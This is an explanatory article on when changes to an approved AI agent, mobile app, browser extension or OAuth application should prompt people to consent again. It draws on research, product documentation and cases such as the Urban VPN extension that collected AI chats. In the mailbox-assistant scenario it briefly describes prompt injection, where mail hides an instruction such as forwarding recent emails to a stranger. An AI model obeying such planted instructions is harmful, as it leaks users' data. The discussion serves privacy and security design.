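# When a change to an approved AI capability requires fresh human consent

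## What a person approves, and how the approved thing can change

Most software that handles personal data asks for permission once. When a person installs an app, adds a browser extension or connects one online service to another, a screen lists what the software will be able to do, and the person clicks "Allow". The software's makers then publish updates, add functions, swap components and rewrite instructions, mostly without involving the person. Eventually the software differs from what the person approved, and somebody has to decide whether to ask again. This decision already arises with phones and browsers, but it is harder with AI agents, which can read mail and move files on a person's behalf, because an agent has more parts that can change and few of the changes show up in a list of permissions.

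### Grants, scopes and triggers

A grant is a recorded approval that states who allowed what, to whom, and for how long. Its scope is the set of data and actions it covers. OAuth is a protocol that lets a person allow one service to act on their account at another without handing over a password. In OAuth, "scope" has the narrower meaning of a named permission string, which Google defines as containing the name of the Google application, the kind of data, and the level of access. For example, one Gmail scope lets an app view messages and settings, and another lets it see and edit labels.

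How a platform divides its scopes limits what a person can approve. Someone who wants to let an assistant write drafts in Gmail but never send them cannot do so with Google's scopes, because the scope for drafts is described as "Manage drafts and send emails". Microsoft's permission *Mail.ReadWrite.Shared* lets an app create, read, update and delete mail, but its description excludes sending. A Google user and a Microsoft user may therefore believe they have made the same decision, although the Google user has also approved outgoing mail.

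Re-consent means asking a human to approve again because the approved thing, or its use, has changed. A trigger is the event or difference that makes a system ask. *Anumati* (Kadaboina, 2026) proposes a consent protocol for agents that call other agents, and defines three triggers: the called service publishes new terms, the calling agent gets a different model, tools or instructions, or the human behind the calling agent changes. The called service can choose which changes cancel the old consent. In Kadaboina's example, a financial service cancels it on a change by either side, while a low-stakes utility does so only when its own terms change. In this protocol the agent consents on its human's behalf, but a system could use the same triggers to ask a person.

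If a platform compares only permission strings, only a new string will trigger a request for fresh consent. Any other change will be silent, meaning that nobody reports it to the person who gave the approval.

### What an agent consists of

An agent is a model together with the software around it, which lets it take actions through tools. The model is a large set of numbers, called weights, that are fixed by training. It turns text into more text, and by itself it cannot open a mailbox or remember last week's conversation. *Towards Portable Specification of the Agent Harness* (2026) lists the minimum a model needs to work as an agent: memory to carry information from one call to the next, tools to act with, and a loop in which the agent receives a prompt, calls the model, carries out an action, observes the result and starts over.

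The software around the model is usually called the harness. *The Last Harness You'll Ever Build* (2026) uses the formula "Agent = Model + Harness" and counts everything except the model as harness, including the setting that selects which model to run. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses the term more narrowly. Its *Trustworthy agents in practice* divides an agent into model, harness, tools and environment, and uses "harness" only for the instructions and guardrails.

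For questions of consent the labels matter less than the parts:

- The system prompt holds the standing instructions that a developer or operator gives the model before the user writes anything.
- Tools are the functions the model can call. The model learns what each one does from a tool definition, which consists of a name, a description and an input format. Many agents find their tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a widely used standard for calling tools on outside servers.
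- Memory is whatever the agent keeps from one session for use in another.
- Safety checks are rules and filters outside the model, such as a step that holds an outgoing message until the user confirms it.

Any of these can change while the rest stay the same. The longer list in *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (Shajari, 2026) also includes configuration, learned skills, routing and subagents (helper agents that the main agent gives work to). Shajari also points to experimental systems that refine their own prompts, skills and memory while in use. In such a system, the approved thing can change without anyone deciding to change it.

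An AI product can change while its model stays the same, as Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, did in the spring of 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company lowered the default amount of reasoning in early March. Later that month it shipped a change with a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning in some sessions, and in April it added a line to the system prompt limiting the length of answers. Users complained that the product had got worse. The API for outside developers was unaffected. Anthropic had explained the first change in a dialog inside the product, but its account mentions no such notice for the other two.

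Here one company controlled all the parts, which is not the usual arrangement. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 prominent agents as of the end of 2025. Almost all of them ran on GPT, Claude or Gemini models, and apart from the frontier laboratories and the Chinese developers, the companies selling the agents built on another company's model. Twenty supported MCP, so their tools could sit on servers run by a third company. In HubSpot's Breeze, a product for building office agents, the platform selects an OpenAI model automatically, while the business customer fills in the prompt template and decides which actions need approval. Staufer and colleagues observe that neither side fully controls or can see what the other contributes. An employee who approves such an agent approves the combined work of several firms, any of which can change it.

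### Who gives the approval

The end user decides about their own account and data. Inside an organisation, an administrator may decide before the user or in their place. An app can reach data through Microsoft Graph, the programming interface to Microsoft's cloud services, only if the user or an administrator grants it access. Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors* explains that on team and enterprise plans, an owner has to enable the Claude connector for Gmail before any member can sign in, and the organisation's Google administrator may also have to mark Claude as a trusted application.

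A platform's reviewers examine the app on behalf of all its users. Google asks for extra verification of any app that requests scopes it classes as sensitive or restricted. The scopes for reading Gmail messages and for managing drafts are restricted, and a developer who stores data from restricted scopes on servers or transmits it must go through a security assessment.

Regulators get involved where the law treats software as a regulated product or a risky use. *Security and Privacy in Agentic AI* (Jenkins, Kitkowska and colleagues, 2026), which came out of a workshop of thirty experts, gives two European examples. The Medical Device Regulation covers qualifying medical software, and the AI Act places duties on the providers and deployers of high-risk systems.

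One of these approvals cannot replace another. A reviewer at Google can establish whether an app meets the platform's rules but does not know whether a particular employee wants it in a particular mailbox, and the employee cannot inspect the developer's servers. After a change, it may therefore be right to ask only one of the approvers again. Jenkins and colleagues list as open questions who has the authority to suspend an approval when somebody updates an agent or connects it to new tools, and what evidence should restore it.

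### What can follow a change

The mildest response to a change is to leave the existing approval in place without telling anyone. For most bug fixes, nobody would want more than that. An operator can also notify people, as Anthropic did with its dialog about reasoning effort. The change then takes effect whether or not anyone reads the notice, and a person who dislikes the change has to act.

Suspension reverses that burden, because the grant stops working until somebody approves the change. Kadaboina once built a system like this at a consumer technology company. At every session, it compared the version of the terms the user had last accepted with the version in force, and if they differed, it blocked the session until the user accepted the current terms. Suspension can also be partial. Shajari describes a trading agent that trades on its own but has its authority reduced when conditions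 change, so that it can only take smaller positions, make trades that a human approves, or give recommendations.

The most demanding response is a new assessment, which requires somebody to examine or test the changed thing, not just click to approve it, before it may continue. Jenkins and colleagues argue that certifying an agent once is not enough, because an agent that has passed an audit may behave differently after an update or a change of tools. Assessment takes the developer time and money, while saying nothing takes very little of either and leaves the risk with the user. This is one reason not to let developers alone choose between the two.

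### Two ways to get it wrong

Any rule for choosing among these responses has to trade off two errors. One is to let a grant cover something that nobody approved. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) calls this failure "residual authority" and reports a study of it across eight production agents. On three agent systems, the researchers confirmed that authority a user had legitimately granted could still be exploited after the circumstances behind it had changed. Matching each new action against the original approval in finer detail reduced the exposure but did not remove it. This failure can occur even when the agent itself has not changed. Shajari's trading agent, for example, may have been approved on the assumption that markets would be calm, and a severe disruption can undo that assumption overnight while the model, tools and credentials stay the same.

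The other error is to ask so often that people stop paying attention to what they approve, a problem called consent fatigue. At Kadaboina's former company, the median time on the acceptance screen was under four seconds. The records showed which version each user had accepted, but not whether anyone had understood it. Anthropic likewise writes that users sometimes tune out repeated prompts when a task takes dozens of actions.

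Asking for consent more often catches more unapproved changes, but only up to a point. Beyond that, people click without reading, and the grant again covers things that nobody has considered, even though there is now a record that somebody agreed to them. Jenkins and colleagues favour agents that ask only when they depart from the expected course, but they leave open where the threshold should be.

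### An assistant for one mailbox

Suppose an employee connects an AI assistant to her work mailbox. She allows it to read only that mailbox and to draft replies, which she will check and send herself. A small software company makes the assistant, using a model from an AI laboratory and mail tools on an MCP server. Her employer's administrator has enabled the product, and the assistant's access has no end date. Over the following year, six things change.

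1. The software company rewords the system prompt. The old text told the model to draft a reply when the user asks for one; the new text tells it to draft a reply to any message that looks urgent.
2. The laboratory puts a new version of the model behind the same name. Tools and permissions stay as they were.
3. The operator of the tool server adds a tool called "send".
4. The tool server moves to another host. The tools keep their names and descriptions, but a different company's machines now handle the mail. On the page for its own Gmail server, Anthropic's *Claude for Gmail* (2025), the operator promises to store no personal information beyond what the OAuth sign-in requires. A new host has made no such promise to anyone.
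5. The assistant gains a memory, so that facts from one email can turn up in a draft months later. Jenkins and colleagues warn that as an agent's memory grows, the tie between the data and the purpose for which the agent collected it loosens.
6. The software company relaxes the filter that scans incoming mail for prompt injections, which are instructions that an attacker hides in a message for the model to follow. Such a message might tell the model to forward the last ten emails to a stranger.

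The changes also interact. A laxer filter is less of a worry when the assistant can only write drafts than when it can also send them.

The third change has already happened in a real product. In December 2025, Anthropic's help page *Using the Gmail and Google Calendar Integrations* still stated that Claude could not create or modify emails. By mid-2026 Claude could save drafts, but the user had to send them. Anthropic added sending in August 2026; 9to5Google called its earlier absence a "notable omission". The connector's tool list, on Anthropic's page *Gmail*, now includes "send_message", "reply" and "forward" alongside "create_draft". By default Claude asks for approval before sending each message, and on team and enterprise plans the owners decide whether members may switch that off. Reactions were mixed, and TechRadar's *'I would rather use my own head than to let Claude reply'* quotes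 a user who feared that Claude would expose prices or another client's intellectual property.

O'Callaghan wrote before the August change that Google's consent screen mentioned permission to send email, but that Anthropic had not switched the function on (*Claude Gmail integration*, a guide from a company that sells its own email assistant). Anyone who connected a mailbox on those terms had approved sending under Google's scopes, even though Anthropic's guidance at the time was that Claude would only draft.

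## Mobile apps: permissions that grow with an update

Phones have permissions similar to the Gmail scope that combines drafting with sending, and app permissions were growing well before AI assistants existed. Every Android app includes a manifest, a file that lists the permissions it requests. The system can compare a new version's list with the old one to identify each permission the developer has added. Over the years, Google has changed how Android handles these additions, mostly so that it prompts users less often.

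### Early Android: no approval, no update

Up to version 5.1, Android asked for all higher-risk permissions at installation, and a person who declined could not install the app. If a new version of an app requested another higher-risk permission, the update did not start until the user accepted that permission, as Calciati, Kuznetsov and colleagues explain in *Automatically Granted Permissions in Android apps* (2020).

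Asking users to approve added permissions had side effects. Some users accepted without thinking, while others stayed on old versions that developers then had to support. Developers also began requesting permissions in the first release that they did not yet need, so that later updates would not need new approval.

In 2014 Google loosened its Play store's rule for notifying users about new permissions by sorting permissions into 13 groups. Lifehacker Australia reported that the store had previously told users about any new permission in an update, but now told them only about a new group. Threatpost reported that Reddit users called the change "stupid" and "dangerous", and quoted a defence by Jon Oberheide of the security company Duo Security. Oberheide asked what the old notice was worth if 99.99 percent of users ignored it, a rhetorical figure, and added that getting updates to people quickly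 may matter more because updates fix security holes. Delaying an update also delays its security fixes, however many people read the notice.

A version of the strict rule also applied in workplaces. Microsoft told administrators of Android for Work that they accepted permissions on behalf of all their users, who would not be prompted. When a new version of an app required more permissions, employees' devices kept the old version until the administrator approved them.

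### What happens now when an update asks for more

Android 6, which came out in October 2015, moved the question from installation to the moment of use. Google's *Permissions on Android* advises developers to ask as late as possible: an app that sends audio messages should request the microphone only after the user has pressed the button to record one. An update that adds a permission now goes through these steps:

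1. The developer adds the permission to the manifest and submits the new version. For certain high-risk permissions the developer also fills in a declaration form, and Google holds the update back while its Play team reviews the request, which can take several weeks.
2. The phone installs the update, usually without involving the user.
3. If the new permission is low-risk, such as setting the wallpaper, Android grants it automatically.
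4. If the permission is higher-risk and the user has granted nothing else in its group, the app has to ask. Android shows a dialog, and the app gets no access unless the user agrees.
5. If the user has already granted another permission in the same group, Android grants the new one without a dialog.

Android still officially lets an app gain some permissions without a new prompt. Under Android 17, an app needs a permission to reach other devices on the local network, and that permission belongs to the "nearby devices" group. Google's *Local network permission* tells developers that users who have already granted another permission in the group, such as Bluetooth, will not see a new prompt. Someone who let an app connect to headphones may therefore also have let it reach the other devices in the house. Privacy Guides' *Android 17 Beta Introduces the Contact Picker and the Local Network Permission*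 (2026) points out that apps have used the local network to recognise the same person across apps and browsers.

Google groups closely related permissions to reduce the number of dialogs, but related permissions can carry very different risks. Akanji, Egele and Stringhini (2026), in *Silent Consent, Persistent Risk*, give the example of an app that reads text messages to pick up login codes. An update can add permission to send messages, including expensive premium-rate ones, and Android does not ask the user because both permissions are in the SMS group. A separate Google Play policy limits this danger by reserving SMS and call-log permissions for apps that the user has made the default for messages, calls or assistance. Calciati and colleagues note that the policy does not apply to other app stores.

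What a user has approved also depends on how Google groups permissions, and its documentation warns developers that a permission can change groups without notice. According to the Android Open Source Project's *Runtime permissions*, the settings screen also manages permissions by group. A user who allowed an app to see photos and later discovers that it can see videos too therefore can't use that screen to withdraw access to videos alone.

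On an iPhone, an app likewise asks for permission when it first tries to use a protected resource, so an update that starts using the camera produces a dialog the first time it needs the camera. The dialog includes the developer's explanation, which under Apple's *App Review Guidelines* must describe the use of the data clearly and completely. Apple also reviews updates, and developers must describe every new feature specifically to the reviewers and list significant changes for users in the "What's New" text. If an app can already read a user's contacts, using them for a new purpose produces no dialog. The guidelines forbid such use without further consent unless the law explicitly permits it, but the iPhone cannot detect a new purpose by comparing permissions, so this rule depends on developers and reviewers.

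### How often apps gain permissions without a dialog

Calciati and colleagues were the first to measure Android's automatic permission grants on a large scale. They collected 2,865,553 app releases from ApkPure, a third-party store, and AndroZoo, a research archive from which they took apps published on Google Play. For each release aimed at Android 6 or later, they compared the manifest with that of the closest earlier release. They counted a new permission as automatically granted if the earlier release had requested one from the same group. By this measure, about 17 percent of the ApkPure apps and 7 percent of the AndroZoo apps had gained at least one permission without a dialog.

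Those figures overstate the harm somewhat. The method assumes that the user had granted everything the earlier release asked for. And of the 2,135 ApkPure apps behind the 17 percent, 1,322 had requested permission to read storage that they could already write to, which the researchers themselves describe as no real gain. (Some of these apps may have gained other permissions as well.)

The researchers also checked whether apps used the permissions they had gained automatically. An automated search found reachable code that used at least 56 percent of these permissions. The share was about three quarters for precise location and for reading text messages. The researchers then ran 400 app files by hand and watched the network traffic. At least 12 percent of the apps sent out the user's exact location, including a currency calculator and a comics reader. One version of Good Habit, a children's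 quiz, asked only for access to the phone's accounts. An update published two days later gained access to the contact list, and the app sent all the contacts to a server as soon as it started. The apps that sent out locations did mention the collection in their privacy policies, which protected the developers but did not amount to asking users for consent.

Akanji and colleagues repeated the exercise on 19.3 million app files. Of 2.2 million apps with more than one version, 381,026, again 17 percent, had gained a permission in a group they already held. The match with the older figure is weak evidence of agreement, because the earlier study had found 7 percent on AndroZoo, which both teams used. The newer sample covers more stores and reaches back to 2013, before Android 6, and for almost a quarter of the apps that gained permissions, the two versions compared came from different stores.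 The practice appears to be fading. The number of apps gaining permissions this way peaked at about 22,000 around 2016 and fell to between 500 and 2,700 a year from 2022 to 2024, although the apps that still do it add more permissions each.

The team's test on actual devices provides stronger evidence. The researchers built pairs of small apps, granted the first version one permission, then installed an update that requested another from the same group. On Android 16, the update got the new permission in all nine groups they tested, with no dialog, notification or separate entry in the settings.

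Malicious apps expand in this way somewhat more often than harmless ones, but most of the difference disappears once the researchers account for the number of permissions an app requests. More than 98 percent of the expanding apps were benign under the study's main threshold for calling an app malicious. A system that asked for consent again only when an app looked suspicious would therefore miss nearly all of these expansions.

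Akanji and colleagues built an app that compares permission lists after each update and notifies the user when an app has gained a permission through its permission group without asking. On one phone with 214 apps, it reported 23 additions in 96 days, or about one every four days. One phone is weak evidence for a general rate, and the test did not measure whether people would read the notices. Still, at a rate this low, the number of interruptions is a weak reason for not notifying users at all.

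Google has so far preferred to redraw the permission groups one at a time. In 2018 it moved the call log out of the phone group and restricted the use of SMS and call-log permissions on Play. By 2020, silent additions of these permissions had fallen by 80 percent compared with 2017. Google is also reducing the need for standing grants. In April, Google (2026) announced a policy requiring apps that do not need broad access to contacts to use a picker, in which the user chooses particular people. Developers have at least 30 days to comply. Android 17 adds a button, described in Google's *Redefining location privacy*, that gives an app the user's precise location for a single use, after which the grant ends and an update cannot quietly enlarge it.

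### Asking again because time has passed

Android and Apple's systems also withdraw old permissions or prompt users to review them when nothing about the app has changed. Since Android 11, the system has withdrawn an app's higher-risk permissions if the user has not opened it for a few months. In 2021, *Making permissions auto-reset available to billions more devices* (Visontay and Jiang) announced that Google would extend this to phones running Android 6 and later. The reset has the same effect as choosing "Deny" in the settings, so a person who returns to the app has to grant the permissions again. A Google spokesperson confirmed to The Register (2021) that the company deliberately does not specify how long "a few months" is, so that developers cannot game the limit.

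This kind of expiry is little trouble for users, because they are asked again only if they want to use the app again. But it has gaps. Developers can ask users to exempt an app, which makes sense for one that parents use to locate their children. Google's *App hibernation* also explains that an app counts as used when another app calls on part of it, so an app can keep its permissions even after its owner has forgotten it.

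Apple asks people to reconfirm some permissions even for apps they are still using. iOS repeatedly asks whether an app may keep tracking the user's location in the background. In the summer of 2024, test versions of macOS Sequoia, Apple's desktop operating system, began asking every week whether screen-recording apps could keep their access. 9to5Mac reported that many developers thought this was a bug until Apple told them otherwise. In the Apple developer forum thread *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps*, someone who used six such apps, which would have meant about 300 prompts a year, asked for an "always allow" button.

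Apple changed the interval between screen recording prompts to a month in response to the complaints, according to MacRumors' *macOS Sequoia Will Require Users to Update Screen Recording App Permissions Monthly* (2024), and the prompt gained a button labelled "Allow For One Month". TidBITS's *Apple Reduces Excessive Sequoia Permission Requests, Shifts to Monthly* still called the reminders "unnecessary and bad for security", and a TidBITS reader said they didn't understand the prompt's wording, which said that the app wanted "to bypass the system private window picker". The monthly prompt remained in the public release, according to Pixel Envy's *MacOS Sequoia Shipped With the Annoying Screen Recording Permissions Dialog*.

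These reactions come from developers and enthusiasts, who use more screen-recording tools than most people, and they can't be used to estimate how many users turned off an app they had forgotten about. A reminder could be valuable to those users, but a prompt that appears every month whether or not the app has changed gives people no reason to think this month is different. Experiments on permission dialogs can test whether people keep reading such prompts.

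### Asking again because the data goes somewhere new

Suppose a user gave a photo app access to their pictures years ago, and its developer now adds captions written by an outside AI company's model. The app already has the permission it needs, so the iPhone shows no dialog, even though the app now sends the pictures to a company the user has never dealt with.

Apple revised its App Store review guidelines on 13 November 2025, according to PPC Land's *Apple tightens App Store age controls and data sharing disclosure*. Rule 5.1.2(i) now requires developers to disclose clearly where they share personal data with third parties, "including with third-party AI", and to get explicit permission first. Under this rule, a new recipient triggers re-consent, and the developer has to write the request because the operating system does not generate one.

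iGeeksBlog's *Apple's New App Review Guidelines Tighten Rules on Apps Sharing Personal Data* found it unclear which AI systems Apple meant and how strictly it would enforce the rule. It does enforce it. In *iOS App Review*, another thread on the developer forum, the developer of an app called Tenkobo quotes a rejection notice concerning its use of Google's Gemini. According to the notice, an app must disclose what data it will send, specify who will receive it and get the user's permission before sending anything. The developer insisted that the app already did all this, had sent Apple a video to prove it, and complained that the reviewers would not explain what was missing. This is one side's account, but it suggests that developers cannot easily tell from the rule what sort of request will pass.

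Because the request has to name the recipient, a developer who switches from Gemini to another company's model has good reason to ask again. Switching to a new model from the same company changes nothing the request must include, and the rule does not mention such a switch. Apple's review can also miss new data sharing, because a developer who already receives users' data on its own server can start forwarding it to an AI company without changing the app. The rule forbids this without permission, but Apple has no new version to examine.

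In 2026, Google similarly told developers that its data rules, including those on disclosure and consent, also apply to third-party AI integrations. Google's *User Data* policy uses a different test, which requires an app to show a prominent notice and obtain consent when the use of the data may fall outside what the user would reasonably expect. This test covers more than new recipients, but the developer has to judge what users expect.

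Android 14 also has a milder automatic response for location data. If an app starts sharing location with third parties or for advertising, the user gets a system notification within 30 days, as Google's *Data safety information is more visible* explains. The app keeps its access unless the user acts. The notification depends on a form that the developer fills in, which can be wrong. 9to5Google reported that users received a warning about Google's own Messages app because its team had ticked the wrong box. If a developer starts sharing locations but leaves the box empty, users get no warning.

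## Browser extensions: updates that are switched off until accepted

A browser extension is a small program that adds functions to a web browser, such as blocking advertisements or filling in passwords. Like an Android app, it lists its permissions in a manifest and normally updates itself. Chrome still requires the user to agree to an update that would give the extension more power, which is a version of the strict rule that Android gave up in 2015. Chrome installs the new version but keeps it switched off until the user agrees, whereas early Android left the old version running.

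### How Chrome compares two versions

Most permissions have a warning, such as "Read and change all your data on the websites you visit", which Chrome shows at installation. When an extension updates, Chrome compares the warnings for the new version's required permissions with those for the permissions the user has already granted. If it finds a new warning, it disables the extension and notifies the user, who can accept the warning and turn the extension back on. Otherwise the update takes effect without asking the user. In *Chrome is disabling the extension after update*, Mishra (2017) asked developers on a Chromium mailing list whether it was normal for an update to disable an extension. Devlin Cronin replied that it was, and that the rule stops extensions from silently increasing their permissions.

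Chrome compares an extension's warnings, not its permissions, so an extension can gain some permissions without triggering the rule. Chromium's *Extension Permissions*, a design document from the open-source project behind Chrome, says the aim is to show as few warnings as possible while keeping them accurate. Some permissions, such as the one for storing data, have no warning because the developers consider them relatively harmless. Others are covered by the warning for a broader permission. For example, an extension that can read the browsing history can already work out which sites the user visits most, so Chrome shows no separate warning for access to a list of those sites. According to Google's *Permission warning guidelines*, the warning for the "tabs" permission does not appear if the extension also requests access to all web addresses.

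An extension can also declare a permission as optional and ask for it later, when the user first needs the function that depends on it. If the user agrees, Chrome adds the permission to its record of everything that user has granted. The result of an update can therefore differ from one user to the next:

| Change in the update | What Chrome does |
|---|---|
| Adds a required permission with a new warning | Disables the extension until the user agrees |
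| Adds a required permission that has no warning | Updates without asking |
| Adds one Google site when the extension can already reach all of them | Updates without asking |
| Makes an optional permission required | Disables the extension only for users who had not granted that permission |
| Brings back a permission that version 1 had and version 2 dropped | Disables the extension only for users who started with version 2 |
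| Adds an optional permission | Updates without asking; the extension must ask before using it |

Although users would learn little from accepting the same warning twice, Chrome's record of their acceptance never expires. An extension can give up an optional permission and regain it much later without a prompt, unless the user has revoked it in the meantime. Chrome can also make the opposite error and disable a version that requires no new permissions. This may happen on a person's second device because Chrome copies the approved version number between devices but not the list of granted permissions, so the second device cannot check whether the permissions have grown.

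### Firefox leaves the old version running

Firefox asks before it installs the update. If the user declines, the previous version keeps working, according to Mozilla's *Requesting the right permissions*. A Chrome user who declines loses the extension, so Firefox puts less pressure on people to agree. But Firefox users who decline, or never notice the request, also miss whatever else the update contained. Mozilla's *Extensions in Firefox 77* (2020) acknowledged that repeated prompts could overwhelm users and that missed requests left some of them on old versions. Mozilla responded by making more permissions optional.

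Firefox's early permission prompts also appeared when there was nothing new to approve. *Revisiting permission prompt for Firefox extensions* (Palant, 2017) describes narrowing an extension's access from all websites to 193 Google domains. Firefox presented the reduced access as "new permissions", and a user immediately complained in a review. *Extensions shouldn't prompt for new permissions that are included in existing permissions*, a bug report filed by bennettcyphers, describes a similar problem with Privacy Badger, which already had access to every site but triggered a prompt when an update named twitter.com. Chrome avoids both false alarms by merging warnings. Without this merging, developers have a reason not to reduce their extensions' access.

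### What a new warning costs the developer

*I lost 50,000 Chrome extension users after adding required permissions*, by Maddock, gives the clearest figures on how many users an extension can lose this way. Maddock's extension worked with a website for watching videos in sync, and the site needed to open two pop-up windows, one of which Chrome blocked. The permission that would solve this also covered websites' access to cookies, location, the microphone and the camera, and the warning listed them all. After the update, the extension lost 50,000 users in a few days. About 700 people uninstalled it on an ordinary day, so the loss equalled roughly ten weeks of normal uninstalls. Maddock made the permission optional, but the losses continued for another 12 hours while Google reviewed the correction.

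Maddock thought that most of these 50,000 people had stopped using the extension some time before and had left it installed, so they had not necessarily read the warning and objected to it. If Maddock was right, the prompt had some of the same effect as Android's reset for unused apps. Maddock also called the complaints justified, because the permission could do harm in the wrong hands.

A developer who expects such losses has good reason to avoid a second request. Palant (2016) wrote in *Why Mozilla shouldn't copy Chrome's permission prompt for extensions* that a significant percentage of Chrome users never re-enabled an extension after an update, so it was easier to request too much at the start than to add permissions later. Android developers had reacted to their strict rule in the same way. Developers can't request permissions early for browser functions that don't exist yet. But Palant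 observed that Chrome's developers tended to place new functions under existing permissions, which also avoided a prompt and meant that an old approval could come to cover functions that didn't exist when the user gave it.

Palant went further and called Chrome's prompt security theatre that let Google shift the blame to users. A Chromium developer replied under the post that the team had not designed it for that purpose, and Palant conceded that the post exaggerated and the team's intentions had been good. Still, the practical objection holds that ad blockers and password managers need access to every website to work, so their warnings look the same as those of an extension that spies on people.

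Optional permissions are the better way to avoid the loss, and both Google and Mozilla recommend them. Mozilla's example is a note-taking extension that asks for the user's location when they first add a map to a note. The user can see the reason for the request, and if they refuse, they lose only the map. Palant pointed out that this does not suit background work, where there is no click to trigger the request. For work that starts with a click, Chrome's "activeTab" permission gives access only to the current page and ends when the user closes the tab or navigates away. It needs no warning and leaves no lasting access that a later update could exploit.

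### New code and new owners

Of the six changes to the mailbox assistant described earlier, a rule like Chrome's could catch only the added "send" tool, and it would miss that too if the user had already accepted a combined warning for drafting and sending. The other five changes alter what the software does with access it already has.

CyberScoop's *Browser extension sales, updates pose hidden threat to enterprises* describes a test by John Tuckner, founder of the extension security company Secure Annex. Tuckner bought an extension called Website Blocker for $50, paid $5 to transfer it in the Chrome Web Store, and within hours pushed new code to its users. The new code redirected one particular address to a Rick Astley video. The extension already had permission to block and redirect web requests, so Chrome had no new warning to show. The same permission would have allowed a redirect from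 an Office 365 login page to a fake one. Tuckner called it "absolutely impossible" for users to know when an extension changes hands.

Criminals and advertisers buy extensions too. Labnol's *I Sold a Chrome Extension but it was a bad decision* describes the sale of an extension for the news reader Feedly. A month later, the new owners released an update that turned links on every website into affiliate links. The Hacker News (2026) describes a more serious case, QuickLens, an image-search extension with 7,000 users. It changed owners on 1 February 2026, and an update on 17 February kept the search function but also stripped security protections from web pages and fetched JavaScript from an outside server every five minutes.

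The QuickLens update added two permissions, according to eSecurity Planet's *Chrome Extension Hijacked to Push ClickFix Malware*, so it is not a pure case of unchanged permissions. Both are on Mozilla's list of permissions that produce no message in Firefox, although Chrome's list can differ. Comparing permissions would have detected the addition, but comparing warnings might have missed it. A fingerprint of the package, like those some systems take of an agent's tools, would have shown that the package changed in February but not what the server sent afterwards, because the harmful scripts never appeared in the extension's own files.

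A store could tell users when one of their extensions has a new owner, though a change of owner doesn't prove bad intent. At present, users can get this warning from Under New Management, a volunteer-run extension with about 9,000 users, according to Android Authority.

Google reviews updates, and its reviewers can examine the code. Tuckner doubts that they have the resources to keep up, and Bay (2026), in *Chrome Web Store updates*, acknowledges that a surge in submissions has lengthened reviews for many publishers. A clean version also gives little assurance about the next one. Google removed the extension AI Sidebar in January 2026 for taking AI conversations. According to Netskope's *AI Sidebar Extension Monetizes Its Own Updates* (2026), the developer later released a clean update that admitted the wrongdoing, and two weeks later another update added code that opens an affiliate link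 whenever the extension updates.

### Urban VPN Proxy: an update that collected AI chats

Urban VPN Proxy, a free extension that promised privacy, had about 6 million users on Chrome and 1.3 million on Microsoft Edge, as well as a "Featured" badge from Google. A VPN, or virtual private network, hides a person's internet address by sending their traffic through another server. On 9 July 2025 the extension's publisher, Urban Cyber Security, released version 5.5.0. Koi Security, which sells tools for detecting harmful extensions, analysed the code and found that this version had begun to copy users' conversations with AI chatbots.

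When a user opened ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini or one of at least five other services, the extension inserted a script into the page. The script replaced the browser functions that the page uses to send and receive data, so every request and reply passed through the extension first. The script picked out the user's prompts, the chatbot's answers and the timestamps, and the extension sent them to Urban VPN's servers. This happened whether or not the VPN was connected, and users could stop it only by uninstalling the extension.

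Koi found the same code in three other products from the publisher and put the total at more than 8 million users. The store figures it lists add up to about 8.03 million, but these are installation counts. They include people who never used a chatbot and people who installed the extension after July and saw a newer consent screen.

What the publisher told users depended on where they looked:

- The setup screen mentioned "ChatAI communication" in a list of data that the extension processed, and presented this as part of protecting the user.
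- The privacy policy, which The Hacker News' *Featured Chrome Browser Extension* (2025) dates to 25 June, two weeks before the update, stated that the company would collect prompts and outputs and disclose prompts "for marketing analytics purposes". It also described sharing raw browsing data with BiScience, an affiliated data broker.
- The Chrome store listing declared that the developer did not sell data to third parties outside approved uses. It mentioned web history and website content, but not AI conversations.

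People who had installed the extension before July never saw the new setup screen. Chrome and Edge updated it automatically, and Malwarebytes' *Chrome extension slurps up AI chats after users installed it for privacy* (2025) notes that these users would have learned of the change only by reading the updated privacy policy. Koi does not list the extension's permissions before and after the update, but its description of a silent update implies that Chrome showed no new permission warning. That is plausible, since an extension already allowed to read and change every website needs no further permission to read a chatbot's page.

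The press accounts rely largely on analysis by Koi, which has a product to sell, but the publisher's own privacy policy confirms that it collected the chats. Koi's criticism of Google is less well supported. Koi argues that because Google reviews every extension before awarding the badge, its reviewers must have either missed the collecting code or accepted it. But Google may have awarded the badge before July, to a version that did not collect chats. If so, Google's approval, like the users', stayed in place after the extension changed.

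Koi published its findings on 15 December 2025, five months after the update. The four extensions were gone from the Chrome store by 18 December and from the Edge store by 23 December. Koi's researcher could not determine whether Google or the publisher had removed them from Chrome's store, though Google had taken away the badges the day before. The publisher uploaded harmless versions in January 2026, and by March researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks had found three of the extensions available on Chrome again.

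### Making a new use of data visible

Firefox could now alert users to an update like this one, provided the developer declared the new data collection honestly. Since 3 November 2025, developers of new extensions have had to declare in the manifest which types of data the extension collects or sends elsewhere. According to Mozilla's *Firefox built-in consent for data collection and transmission*, if an update adds a required data type, Firefox shows the user that addition. Older extensions do not have to comply yet.

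The types are broad. "Website content" covers anything visible on a page, so an extension that already declares it could start collecting chats without declaring a new type. The types also don't specify who receives the data or why, so a developer who begins selling browsing records that the extension already collects has no new type to declare. Firefox can show only what the developer declares.

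Google has tightened its written policy. From 1 August 2026, extensions may collect only data that is strictly necessary for their disclosed purpose (Walton, 2026, *Chrome Web Store policy updates*). A VPN that gathers chats for marketing would break this rule even if its users had agreed to it. For changes that are still permitted, Google's *Disclosure Requirements* requires developers to get new users' informed consent to the collection and use of their data. Existing users need only receive a prominent notice that the practices have changed, unless the law requires more. A developer may therefore need consent from one user but not another to collect the same data through the same extension.

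## OAuth: asking again when an application wants more access

In OAuth, an application needs fresh consent when it requests access that the user has not yet approved, because the service that holds the user's data often cannot inspect the application itself. Phones and browsers hold a copy of the software they run, so they can compare a new version with the old one. But an application connected through OAuth often runs on its developer's own servers. Google, for example, can see a mail assistant's requests but not changes to its software.

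### From the consent screen to the tokens

*The OAuth 2.1 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, Parecki and Lodderstedt, 2026) defines four roles. If an assistant connects to Gmail, the person with the mailbox is the resource owner and the assistant is the client. Gmail is the resource server, and Google's sign-in service is the authorization server, which asks for consent and issues credentials. The document is a draft meant to replace the 2012 version of the standard.

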